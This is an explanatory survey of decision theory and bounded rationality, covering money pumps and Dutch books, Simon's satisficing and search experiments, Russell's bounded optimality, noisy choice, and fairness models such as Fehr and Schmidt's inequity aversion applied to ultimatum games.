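Another method is to set a minimum score for each goal. If the traveller requires at least 5 on both, only the train passes, and the flight fails however comfortable it is. This avoids comparing comfort with carbon emissions, but it has awkward results. An option that scores 10 and 4 fails, while one that scores 5 and 5 passes. If the minimum is 7 on both, nothing passes and the traveller must decide which minimum to lower.

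An agent can also rank its goals strictly, for instance by choosing the safest option and using price only to break ties. Its preferences are complete and transitive, but they violate another axiom, roughly that nothing is infinitely more important than anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mathematicians have developed versions of expected utility without that axiom, so this agent is not far from the standard model.

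A more serious problem arises when the agent compares options two at a time and prefers whichever wins on more goals. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners in this way:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

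A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. An agent that prefers whichever option wins on two of the three goals will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Seventeen of the students had exactly this cycle of preferences, so this sensible-looking rule left them with no best option.

Researchers disagree about how common such cycles are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later reviews found that experimenters often compared choices made at different times, and people can reasonably change their minds. Choices that look intransitive can also help an animal gather the most food over time, because the food now in front of it may indicate what will be available soon.

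### Dutch books and money pumps

The textbook argument that inconsistent agents can lose money applies to beliefs as well as preferences. For beliefs, it uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss although each looks fair to the person taking it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this version of the argument in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 percent chance of no rain. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they will have spent €1.20 to receive €1.

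A person with fragmented beliefs can be exploited in the same way. On Nassau Street, Lewis would infer that the railway ran east–west and might pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. On the train, he might pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the railway runs north–south. At most one ticket can pay out, so he loses at least 80 cents. The railway actually runs northeast–southwest, so neither ticket pays out and he loses the full $1.80.

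Someone whose probabilities obey the standard rules cannot suffer a guaranteed loss of this kind. However, the argument assumes that people will take any bet at what they consider a fair price, and that they will take several bets together if they would take each alone. A cautious person could avoid the loss by refusing to bet with strangers, but they would still have two incompatible estimates of the chance of rain when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

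For preferences, the argument is known as the money pump. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, will pay €1 for each swap, and starts with C:

1. It pays €1 to exchange C for B.
2. It pays €1 to exchange B for A.
3. It pays €1 to exchange A for C.

It has C again and is €3 poorer. Ten rounds would cost it €30.

Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that an agent that foresees later offers can refuse to trade. Suppose that the agent knows all three offers in advance, and that the deals end as soon as it refuses one. It can see that if it accepts A, it will then exchange A for C. The second offer therefore amounts to giving up B for C, and the agent prefers B. It accepts the first offer and declines the second, so it has paid €1 for B, which it prefers to C.

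Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz (2020) answered with a pump that works on an agent with perfect foresight. This time the agent already has A. A trader offers to go away for €1. If the agent declines, the trader will offer a free exchange of A for B, and if the agent declines that too, a free exchange of A for C.

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would exchange A for C because it prefers C. When the trader offers B, the agent is therefore choosing between B and C, and it would take B. So it must now choose between paying €1 to keep A and ending up with B. It prefers A even after paying, so it pays. Yet it could have kept A without paying by refusing every offer.

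The agent could instead decide at the start to refuse every offer and then keep to that decision. Edward McClennen defended this policy, which he called resolute choice. It protects the agent's money, but when the last offer comes, the agent must turn down C even though it prefers C to A. A cyclic agent can therefore protect itself from the money pump only by ignoring one of the preferences in its cycle, which is much of what the argument was meant to prove.

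Agents may rarely meet such a trader, who must know their preferences and control the order of the offers. People also learn from such trades. When Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) traded repeatedly against students whose choices between gambles contradicted the prices they put on those gambles, the contradictions soon disappeared.

People with conflicting goals may be unable to rank some options, rather than having cyclical preferences. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, even if the lawyer's salary rises by €1,000. If they were indifferent between the two careers, the extra €1,000 would make them prefer law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the requirement to rank every pair of options more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality.

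Such a person can also lose money. They might exchange the better-paid legal career for music, then music for the ordinary legal career, and end up worse off than they began. But their preferences don't require either exchange. Elliott Thornley (2023) proposed that an agent can prevent the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, a person who has given up the better-paid legal career for music would refuse to exchange music for the ordinary one. The agent has to remember its past options, and two agents with identical preferences may act differently because of their histories. But unlike the resolute agent with cyclic preferences, this one avoids the loss without refusing anything it prefers to what it has.

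## What does it mean to settle for "good enough"?

An agent that cannot rank every pair of options may still know which ones are acceptable. Someone selling a house can decide to take the first offer of at least $15,000 without knowing what the best offer would be or when it would come. This is called satisficing. The agent searches until an option meets a set standard, its aspiration level, and then takes it. Satisficing is the best-known model of bounded rationality, but many economists think it is just optimisation with search costs.

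### Simon's procedure

The house seller example comes from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, saw no evidence that people perform the calculations of expected utility theory in complex choices, or that they could. He began by simplifying the agent's utilities. The seller sorts prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of scoring each one.

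Any seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon argued that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. He added that grading offers only as acceptable or unacceptable can be a fair approximation if money above the acceptable price adds little to the seller's satisfaction.

His procedure can be written as a short algorithm:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Examine the next option.
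3. If it meets the level, take it and stop.
4. If it does not, lower the level if the search is proving hard, and return to step 2.
5. If the search was easy, start the next one with a higher level.

Simon offered the adjustments in steps 4 and 5 as a "vague principle" and did not say how large they should be. Lowering the level ensures that the agent eventually finds something acceptable. Raising it leaves fewer acceptable options, which makes the choice easier to predict. An agent can also keep its standards and look for options it had not considered. Simon called agents more persistent the more they rely on this method.

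A modeller has to fill in details that affect how the agent behaves. In *Simon's bounded rationality*, Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) suggest that a seller who receives many offers just below the acceptable price may raise that price. Under the algorithm above, the seller would treat the same offers as failures and lower the acceptable price.

Simon used two positions from the middle of a chess game to test how much work the approach could save. The next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could be played in about 10<sup>24</sup> ways. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

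In his 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon introduced the word "satisfice" and asked when such simple methods are enough. He imagined an animal looking for food on a branching network of paths. It wanders until it sees food and then goes straight there. Suppose one junction in 10,000 has food, each junction leads to ten more, and the animal can survive 100 moves without eating. If it can see three moves ahead, each step reveals about 1,000 new junctions, so it can inspect 97,000 in time to reach any food. Its chance of starving is 0.9999<sup>97,000</sup>, or about 0.006 percent. If it follows the same rule but can see only one move ahead, it inspects 990 junctions and its chance of starving is 91 percent.

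For choices with several goals, Simon gave each goal its own aspiration level, much as a traveller might set minimum scores for comfort and the environment. In Reinhard Selten's aspiration adaptation theory (1998), an agent lowers these levels one goal at a time when no option meets them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, machine-learning engineers sometimes maximize one goal and settle for "good enough" on the others, by making a program as accurate as possible within fixed limits on its running time and false alarms.

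### A worked example

Suppose that offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each look at an offer costs 0.02. An agent takes the first offer of at least *a*. A fraction 1 − *a* of offers qualify, so the agent needs 1/(1 − *a*) looks on average. The offer it accepts lies, on average, halfway between *a* and 1. If *c* is the cost of a look, the agent's expected net gain is:

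$$V(a) = \frac{1+a}{2} - \frac{c}{1-a}$$

A higher cut-off brings a better offer but a longer search. The net gain is greatest when (1 − *a*)² = 2*c*, so the optimal cut-off is:

$$a^* = 1 - \sqrt{2c}$$

With a cost of 0.02, this is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The table compares it with two other aspiration levels.

| Aspiration level | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Average cost of looking | Net gain |
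|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

The agent with a standard of 0.6 loses only 6 percent of the best possible result, while the one with a standard of 0.95 loses 28 percent, even though 0.95 is closer to the optimum.

The perfectionist can recover most of its lost gain by lowering its standard after each offer it refuses. If it starts at 0.95 and lowers the standard by 0.05 each time, its expected net gain rises from 0.575 to about 0.76. It doesn't need to know what a look costs or how offers are distributed. But an agent that lowers its standard too quickly will accept poor offers.

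### Is satisficing just optimisation with search costs?

In 1961 the economist George Stigler treated information as something people buy. In his account, shoppers keep searching until the expected benefit of another look no longer covers its cost. In the example, this gives the cut-off of 0.8. An economist who sees someone use 0.6 instead can say that this person finds looking more tedious than the modeller assumed, since 0.6 is optimal if each look costs them 0.08.

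Any satisficer can be redescribed this way, because a cut-off of *a* is optimal when each look costs (1 − *a*)²/2. Even the perfectionist's cut-off of 0.95 is optimal if each look costs 0.00125. An observer who knows only which offers a person accepts therefore can't tell a satisficer from an optimiser with the matching cost.

To calculate 0.8, however, the optimiser must know both the cost of a look and the distribution of offers, while the satisficer only has to recognise whether the current offer meets its standard. Simon worked out the optimal policy for the house seller in an appendix. The best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and pricing optimally from then on, just as the optimal cut-off of 0.8 in the example equals the expected net gain. To find that price, the seller needs almost complete information about the chances of every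 offer on every later day. Simon thought real sellers would start high, watch the offers and adjust.

He accepted that an agent could have an optimal degree of persistence if it knew its search costs and could measure them in the same units as its payoffs. But he argued that agents generally do not know these costs.

The two agents also respond differently to change, and experimenters can look for these differences. If the cost of a look falls from 0.02 to 0.005, an optimiser that knows this immediately raises its cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9. A satisficer has no reason to change its standard, because acceptable offers are no easier to find. If instead the market collapses and no offer exceeds 0.5, an informed optimiser immediately lowers its cut-off to about 0.36, whereas a satisficer with a standard of 0.6 keeps refusing offers until repeated failure lowers its standard.

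An optimiser that takes the effort of calculating into account faces a further problem. Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017), in *When and how to satisfice*, credit the economist John Conlisk with pointing out an infinite regress. The agent should first work out how much calculation is worthwhile, but working that out also takes effort, which it should take into account too, and so on. A satisficer avoids the regress by using a standard that it has not shown to be optimal.

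### How people search in experiments

Dean (2017) explains in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that researchers can't test satisficing from final choices alone and also need to observe the search. If a satisficer always examines options in the same order, their choices will look like those of an optimiser who ranks the acceptable options by their place in that order. If the order can vary from one choice to the next, any choice is consistent with satisficing, because the chosen option may have been good enough and the first one they saw.

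In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) asked students at New York University to choose between sums written out in words, each worth its answer in dollars. Each set contained 10, 20 or 40 sums, and each sum had three or seven additions and subtractions. In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the most valuable sum 38 percent of the time, and their choices were worth an average of $3.12 less than the best option, or 17 percent of what they could have won. With 40 sums of seven operations each, they missed the best one 65 percent of the time, and the average shortfall was $7.12.

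The researchers then gave 76 students the same kinds of choices under a different payment rule. Students could change their selection at any time during two minutes, and they were paid for the one they held at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards. This gave them a reason to switch as soon as they found a better sum. If someone works through the sums one by one and switches only to better ones, each new selection will be worth more than the last. For almost 70 percent of the students, more than 90 percent of switches fitted this pattern. Caplin and colleagues also compared each student with simulated students who chose at random, and 68 of the 76 fitted the pattern better than at least 95 percent of the simulated students.

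Most of these 68 students stopped early if, and only if, they had found a sum worth more than a certain amount. For short sums, the estimated amount rose from $9.54 with 10 options to $15.54 with 40. The standard theory of optimal search does not predict this rise, because the value of another look depends on its cost and on the distribution of prizes, not on how many options remain. Aspiration levels that rise when good options are easy to find could explain it. The estimates were lower for long sums, at $6.36 with 10 options, which does fit optimal search if long sums take more effort. (The introduction to a draft by Caplin and colleagues says instead that the amount rose with complexity.)

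The payment rule made a new discovery less likely to affect the payment as time passed, so an optimal searcher should have become willing to stop at lower values. The researchers found no sign that students did this. They suggested that students were using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, as Simon had proposed. But they also found some evidence that students set lower standards overall under this payment rule than under the ordinary one, as optimal search predicts. The students seem to have responded to incentives without calculating the best response.

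The researchers tested and rejected another explanation, that students examined every sum but made arithmetic mistakes. This explanation required very large errors, predicted better results than students achieved in large and complex sets, and could not explain why they nearly always switched to a more valuable sum.

The experiment supports Simon's account of how people search more strongly than his account of what they don't know. The researchers had shown the students a graph of how the prizes were distributed, and anyone could calculate the correct value of each sum, whereas a house seller has neither advantage.

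Other studies also find a mixture of satisficing and optimising. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose between items under time pressure. Participants were good at picking the best item they had looked at, but their stopping rule combined features of satisficing and optimal search. *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market* (Brown, Flinn and Schotter, 2011) notes that standard models imply that a job seeker's minimum acceptable wage stays constant, whereas the evidence strongly suggests that it falls as the search goes on. Simon's rule predicts such a fall, though dwindling savings could also cause it.

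Hey and colleagues tested a theory by the economist Charles Manski about when and how people should satisfice. Their 48 participants each faced 100 problems in which they knew only that the payoffs lay between 1 and 100. They could take the lowest payoff for free, pay a large fee to receive the highest, or pay a smaller fee to ask whether any payoff reached a level they chose. They could ask repeatedly, paying each time.

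Manski's agent has no probabilities to work with, so it minimises its maximum regret, the largest possible gap between its result and the best one available. It sets each aspiration level halfway between the lowest and highest values still possible. If each question costs *k*, the agent plans to ask log<sub>2</sub>(99/*k*) questions, rounded down. When a question costs 1, it asks at most six, and it buys the highest payoff outright only if that costs no more than 6 + 99/2<sup>6</sup>, or about 7.55. The participants' behaviour matched the theory's predictions about how to satisfice better than its predictions about when to do so. But they knew all the fees, so the experiment did not test Simon's claim about agents that don't know their costs.

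Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from used-car dealers. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer studied 628 of them and found that 97 percent relied on a form of satisficing. Most priced a car in the middle of the range for similar cars, then cut the price by about 3 percent if it had not sold after 24 days. Nineteen percent set a low price and left it unchanged. Dealers with more local competitors cut prices sooner, adapting the rule to their market.

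### The best program for a limited machine

Simon wanted to describe how people choose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asked what the designer of a limited machine should aim for. In 1997 he distinguished four kinds of rationality, which a chess program can illustrate:

- **Perfect rationality:** The program instantly makes the best move that its information allows.
- **Calculative rationality:** The program would eventually find the move that was best when it began to think. A program that examines every possible continuation qualifies, even if it would need billions of years.
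- **Metalevel rationality:** The program chooses its calculations as well as its moves, and continues thinking only while the expected improvement is worth the time.
- **Bounded optimality:** The program performs at least as well, on average, as any other program that could run on the same machine in the same environment.

Bounded optimality can be written as:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_M} V(\pi, M, E)$$

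The set Π<sub>*M*</sub> contains every program that machine *M* can run, and *V* is the expected utility of running program π on that machine in environment *E*.

Russell and Devika Subramanian illustrated the idea in 1995 with a machine that sorts letters. Suppose letters arrive on a belt once a second. One program reads 90 percent of addresses correctly and takes half a second per letter. Another reads 99 percent correctly but takes two seconds, so it never finishes before the next letter arrives. The faster program is the better choice here, but the slower one would be better if the belt slowed to one letter every three seconds.

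Bounded optimality avoids the infinite regress because the machine does not have to work out how much thinking is worthwhile. The designer takes on that problem instead, and may find it very hard to search through all possible programs. A satisficing program could be bounded-optimal, but the designer would have to show that no other program does better on the same machine.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply similar reasoning to the human mind. In resource-rational analysis, described in their 2020 review, researchers first identify the problem a mental process solves. They then list the methods the mind could plausibly use, estimate the time and effort each takes, and find the one that best balances these against accuracy. Finally, they compare that method's predictions with what people do and revise their assumptions if necessary.

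Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to an initial number. Someone estimating the length of a river might start at 1,000 km and adjust upwards in small steps. Each step reduces the expected error but takes time, so at some point another step isn't worth the effort. Stopping there leaves the estimate biased towards 1,000 km. On this view, the bias results from a sensible use of limited time.

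### Can a modeller explain anything by choosing the costs?

Critics object that resource-rational models can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the search example, every cut-off between 0 and 1 is optimal for some cost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people's behaviour does not match what a rational analysis prescribes, a common response is to change the model's goal or constraints. A researcher who keeps doing this will eventually get a match.

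Defenders can answer as defenders of wider utility functions do, by estimating the cost in one setting and testing it against choices in another. If someone facing offers between 0 and 1 uses a cut-off of 0.6 because looking costs them 0.08, then with offers between 0 and 10 and the same cost, their optimal cut-off is 10 − √(2 × 10 × 0.08), or about 8.7. They should hold out for 87 percent of the largest possible prize instead of 60 percent. If they stay at 60 percent, the explanation is wrong.

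Lieder and colleagues ran this kind of test on anchoring in 2018. They varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. As the model predicted, participants adjusted further from the anchor when the penalty for errors was high, and less far when the penalty for time was high.

A failed prediction is not always decisive, however. The students choosing sums did not lower their standards over time, as optimal search required. A modeller could say that working out how to lower them was too much effort, but that explanation would need its own test, perhaps by telling students the optimal rule and seeing whether they used it.

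### When ignoring information improves accuracy

Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that "fast and frugal" heuristics, rules that use little information and calculation, can be more accurate than complicated methods even when thinking takes no time or effort. They therefore disagree that people use simple rules only to save effort.

One of these rules, take-the-best, handles questions such as which of two German cities has more people. A person using it considers clues in order of reliability. They might first ask whether either city is a state capital, then whether it has a football team in the top division. They stop at the first clue that distinguishes the cities and choose the one it points to.

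In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 prediction problems. Regression used 7.7 clues on average and take-the-best used 2.4. Regression was right slightly more often on the data used to set up the methods, 77 percent of the time against 75, but take-the-best was right more often on new data, 71 percent against 68.

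A flexible method can fit chance patterns in a small sample as if they were real, so its predictions vary a lot from sample to sample. A simple rule may be wrong in a consistent way, but its predictions vary less, and its total error can be smaller. With enough data, this advantage shrinks or disappears.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that for almost every standard data set, some simple scoring rule predicts well, but no single rule does well on all of them. A theory of heuristics therefore needs to specify which rule a person will use in which situation. Otherwise, researchers can choose whichever rule fits after seeing the results, much as others can choose costs to fit them.

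### Choosing with mistakes

Another way to model imperfect choice leaves out the search and adds random error. In noisily rational, or Boltzmann, choice, better options are chosen more often, but not always. The probability of choosing option *a* is:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

*U*(*a*) is the utility of option *a*, and the sum covers all the available options *b*. The number β measures precision. When β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose any option, and as β grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best option.

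With two options, only the gap between their utilities matters. If the gap is 1, the agent chooses the better option 73 percent of the time when β is 1, and 95 percent of the time when β is 3. Doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer cannot tell from choices alone whether someone cares more about the outcome or makes fewer mistakes. The formula is still convenient for programs that infer people's preferences, because one odd choice does not rule out an otherwise good explanation.

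Noisy choice and satisficing predict different mistakes. Suppose a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.6 examines two options in random order. If they are worth 0.65 and 0.95, it takes whichever it sees first, so it picks the better one half the time. If they are worth 0.55 and 0.65, it always picks the better one, because the other is below its aspiration level. A noisy chooser with a β of 3 picks the better option 71 percent of the time in the first case and only 57 percent in the second. Satisficers make large mistakes among acceptable options, while noisy choosers make most of their mistakes when the options are nearly equal.

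The formula also gives implausible predictions when two options are nearly the same. If a traveller is equally likely to choose a car or a red bus, adding a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one reduces the predicted chance of driving from one half to one third. But the colour of the bus should hardly matter to someone deciding whether to drive.

Random error can result from limited attention. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) studied an agent that loses utility in proportion to how much uncertainty it removes by gathering information. If the options look alike before the agent investigates them, its best strategy produces choices that follow the noisy-choice formula exactly, and β falls as the loss per unit of information rises. Choices that fit the formula can therefore come from careful optimisation as well as carelessness.

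In games, people also have to decide how many steps of reasoning to take about what others will do, and level-k models limit that number. Suppose everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random, so the average level-0 guess is 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33, a level-2 player expects others to pick 33 and picks 22, and so on. Perfectly rational players who all know that the others are rational pick 0. When Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in 1995, the average first guess was about 37, and many guesses were near 33 or 22. But a player's level does not seem to be a fixed trait, so modellers can't assume it stays the same from one game to another. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber (2015) estimated people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between their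 levels in one and their levels in the other.

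## Why do people refuse unfair offers, and how is fairness modelled?

In the ultimatum game, players need hardly any reasoning to find the selfish choice, but they often don't make it. One player, the proposer, receives a sum, say €10, and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their part, and if not, both get nothing. The players are usually anonymous to each other and often play only once.

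*Homo economicus* would accept any positive offer, because even €1 is better than nothing. As proposer, it would offer an agent like itself the smallest amount the rules allow and keep the rest.

### What people offer and refuse

The economist Werner Güth obtained 1,000 German marks for experiments at a 1977 workshop for game theorists and social psychologists. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recall that he wanted the simplest possible form of bargaining. He avoided face-to-face negotiation because attraction or prior acquaintance could have affected the results.

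Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) published the first results in *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining*. According to Falk's lectures, *Experimental and Behavioral Economics*, the 21 proposers offered 37 percent on average, and seven of them offered half. When the players returned a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent and only two proposers offered half. Responders refused five of the 21 offers in that second session, so practice had not made them willing to accept any amount.

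Later experiments gave similar results. In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average, and responders refused 16 percent of offers. The refusal rate is low partly because proposers make few very low offers. Students refuse offers of 20 percent about half the time.

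Larger sums weaken the effect but rarely remove it. Oosterbeek and colleagues found smaller offers and fewer refusals when more money was at stake. In one of Lisa Cameron's experiments in Indonesia, the sum was worth three months' income, and 57 percent of proposers still offered between 40 and 50 percent of it. However, Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) raised the sum to about 1,600 hours' pay in north-east India, and only one of 24 responders refused at that level. Their instructions encouraged proposers to make low offers.

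### Generosity or fear of refusal?

A proposer who offers 40 percent may be generous, or may expect responders to refuse a lower offer. Suppose responders refuse €2 out of €10 half the time and almost always accept €4. Offering €2 then earns the proposer 0.5 × 8 = €4 on average, while offering €4 earns nearly €6. A rational proposer who cared only about money would therefore also offer €4 if they knew these refusal rates.

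The dictator game removes the fear of refusal, because the recipient has to take whatever the first player gives. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, summarise the usual results with students. In the ultimatum game, the most common offer is half and the average is 40 to 45 percent. In the dictator game, the most common gift is nothing and the average is 20 to 30 percent. By this comparison, fear of refusal accounts for somewhat less than half of a typical ultimatum offer.

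The remaining generosity depends heavily on circumstances. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games found that 64 percent of dictators gave something. But when Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) ran the game so that even the experimenters could not tell who had given what, about two thirds of dictators gave nothing. People also share less when they think they have earned their position. Güth and Kocher describe ultimatum games in which players bid for the two roles at auction, and proposers offered about a third of the sum and hardly ever half.

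The dictator game tests only the behaviour of the person dividing the money. In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses €2 has no further dealings with the proposer and nothing to fear, and knows exactly what refusing will cost. Güth and Kocher therefore regard refusals as stronger evidence against selfishness than generous offers are. Refusing also can't be an attempt to increase the total payoff, as cooperation in other games can be, because it leaves both players with nothing.

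### Fifteen small-scale societies

Nearly all the early players were university students. Henrich and colleagues ran the games in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, including foragers, herders and farmers. They found much more variation than researchers had seen among students, but no society in which people behaved as *homo economicus* would.

The average ultimatum offer ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, whom Henrich (2000) had studied first, to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders came close to the selfish prediction. They refused only one of 21 offers, although about half were 20 percent or less. Machiguenga proposers still offered more than they needed to. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders sometimes refused offers of more than half.

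People often played the games much as they behaved in everyday life. Lamalera's hunters go out in large crews and divide each whale by elaborate rules. Among the Au and the Gnau, accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver, which may explain why some people refused generous offers. In Kenya, Orma players compared a game about contributing to a common fund to *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools.

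Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from cooperating in daily life. These two factors explained a substantial part of the differences between societies, whereas a player's sex, age and wealth did not consistently predict their choices. These correlations are evidence against treating fairness as a fixed quantity that a modeller can measure in students and assign to everyone, although with only 15 societies they can't show that markets make people fairer.

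### The inequity-aversion formula

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal payoffs, whether they have less than others or more. In a game with two players, the utility of player *i* is:

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the player's own payoff and *x<sub>j</sub>* is the other player's. α, often called envy, measures how much the player minds being behind, and β, often called guilt, measures how much they mind being ahead. (This β is unrelated to the precision of noisy choice.) With more than two players, each one compares their payoff with everyone else's and averages the results, but doesn't care about inequality among the others.

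Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, since a player with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a euro just to reduce their lead over someone else by a euro.

Suppose a responder with an α of 0.5 receives an offer of €2 out of €10. Accepting leaves them €6 behind, so its utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and has a utility of 0, so the responder refuses. Accepting an offer of €3 has a utility of 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so they accept.

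If *s* is the share on offer and is less than half, accepting is worthwhile when *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) is at least 0. Rearranging gives the lowest share that the responder will accept:

$$s_{\min} = \frac{\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

The smallest share the responder will accept is one quarter when α is 0.5, one third when α is 1, and four ninths when α is 4. It never reaches half, so the responder always accepts an equal split.

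How fair the proposer wants to be depends on β, their dislike of being ahead. Each euro they hand over costs them €1 but reduces their lead by €2, which is worth 2β to them. If β is above 0.5, they prefer to offer half even when nobody can refuse. If β is below 0.5, they offer only as much as they need to for the offer to be accepted. The model therefore predicts that a dictator, whose offer cannot be refused, will give either half or nothing, but many give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and suggest that some people's dislike of being ahead does not grow in proportion to their lead.

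Their formula also implies that the lowest acceptable share is the same for €10 as for €10,000, but people refuse less often when the stakes are very high. A modeller could fix this by making the dislike of inequality grow more slowly than the payoffs, though the formula would then be somewhat more complicated.

### How one selfish player can change the outcome

Fehr and Schmidt chose a mixture of people that roughly fits the results of ultimatum games. They assumed that 30 percent of people have an α of 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 4. A selfish proposer who knows this mixture but not the particular responder has the following prospects:

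| Share offered | Responders who accept | Proposer's average share |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| One quarter | 60% | 0.45 |
| One third | 90% | 0.60 |
| Four ninths | 100% | 0.56 |

The best offer is one third, so even the selfish proposer looks fairly generous.

The same mixture can produce very unequal results when players compete. Alvin Roth and colleagues (1991) had nine proposers make offers to a single responder, who could accept only the highest. In all four countries where they ran the game, the responder was getting almost everything within five or six rounds. An inequity-averse proposer might as well try to win, because holding back can't prevent the unequal result. Another proposer would win instead, leaving them behind both that proposer and the responder.

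A few selfish members can also undermine a group's cooperation. Suppose four players in a public-goods game can each put money into a common fund, which pays every player 40 cents for each euro contributed. Each euro earns the group a net 60 cents but loses the contributor 60 cents, so *Homo economicus* gives nothing. An inequity-averse player may be happy to give if everyone else does, but resents giving when others keep their money.

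Across the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 percent of 1,042 players contributed nothing in the final round. But in an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that let players pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80 percent contributed everything in the final round. According to the formula, people with a high α will pay to punish a free rider if taking away a euro costs them less than a euro, because this narrows the gap in earnings. Selfish players then contribute to avoid being punished.

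In these explanations, the players have the same preferences in every game. The games differ in whether a single player can enforce a fairer result. A model in which everyone is selfish can explain the competitive market but not the punishment, and one in which everyone is simply generous has the opposite problem.

### Did the authors choose the numbers to fit?

Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked objected in 2010 to how Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the parameters of their fairness model. Results from ultimatum games are consistent with many mixtures of people who care about fairness to different degrees, so a modeller can choose a mixture that also fits the results of other games. The model's success in those games is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

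Fehr and Schmidt gave 40 percent of people a β of 0.6 because about that many proposers offer half. But any β between 0.5 and 1 would lead a proposer to offer half, so 0.55 fits the ultimatum game as well as 0.6. The two values lead to different predictions in the public-goods game with a return of 40 cents. Contributing a euro costs a player 60 cents and reduces their lead over each of the others by a euro, which is worth β euros to them. Players with a β of 0.6 are therefore just willing to contribute, while players with a β of 0.55 are not.

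Fehr and Schmidt had themselves called their comparison across games "rather crude". In their reply to Binmore and Shaked, they pointed to later work in which they used a simplified version of the mixture to predict behaviour in new experiments on employment contracts. Many employers in those experiments preferred promising a voluntary bonus to writing an enforceable contract, a choice that would be foolish if everyone were selfish. This answers part of the objection, because Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the mixture before these experiments.

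Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann (2011) ran a more demanding test, in which the same people played four different games. The formula predicted the overall pattern of choices fairly well, but it was poor at predicting a person's choices in one game from their choices in another. It may therefore be adequate for simulating a population but not for predicting how any individual in it will behave.

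Researchers have since estimated the parameters directly. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. The average α was 0.467, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The average β was 0.331, and the equivalent range was 0.266 to 0.396. A responder with the average α would refuse offers below 24 percent of the total, while a dictator with the average β would give nothing.

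Some of these results conflict with the original assumptions. In 83 of the 140 pairs of estimates, α was no larger than β, so the people in those studies minded being ahead at least as much as being behind. About 40 percent of the estimates of α were zero or negative. α and β were also essentially uncorrelated, so how much someone dislikes being behind does little to predict how much they dislike being ahead.

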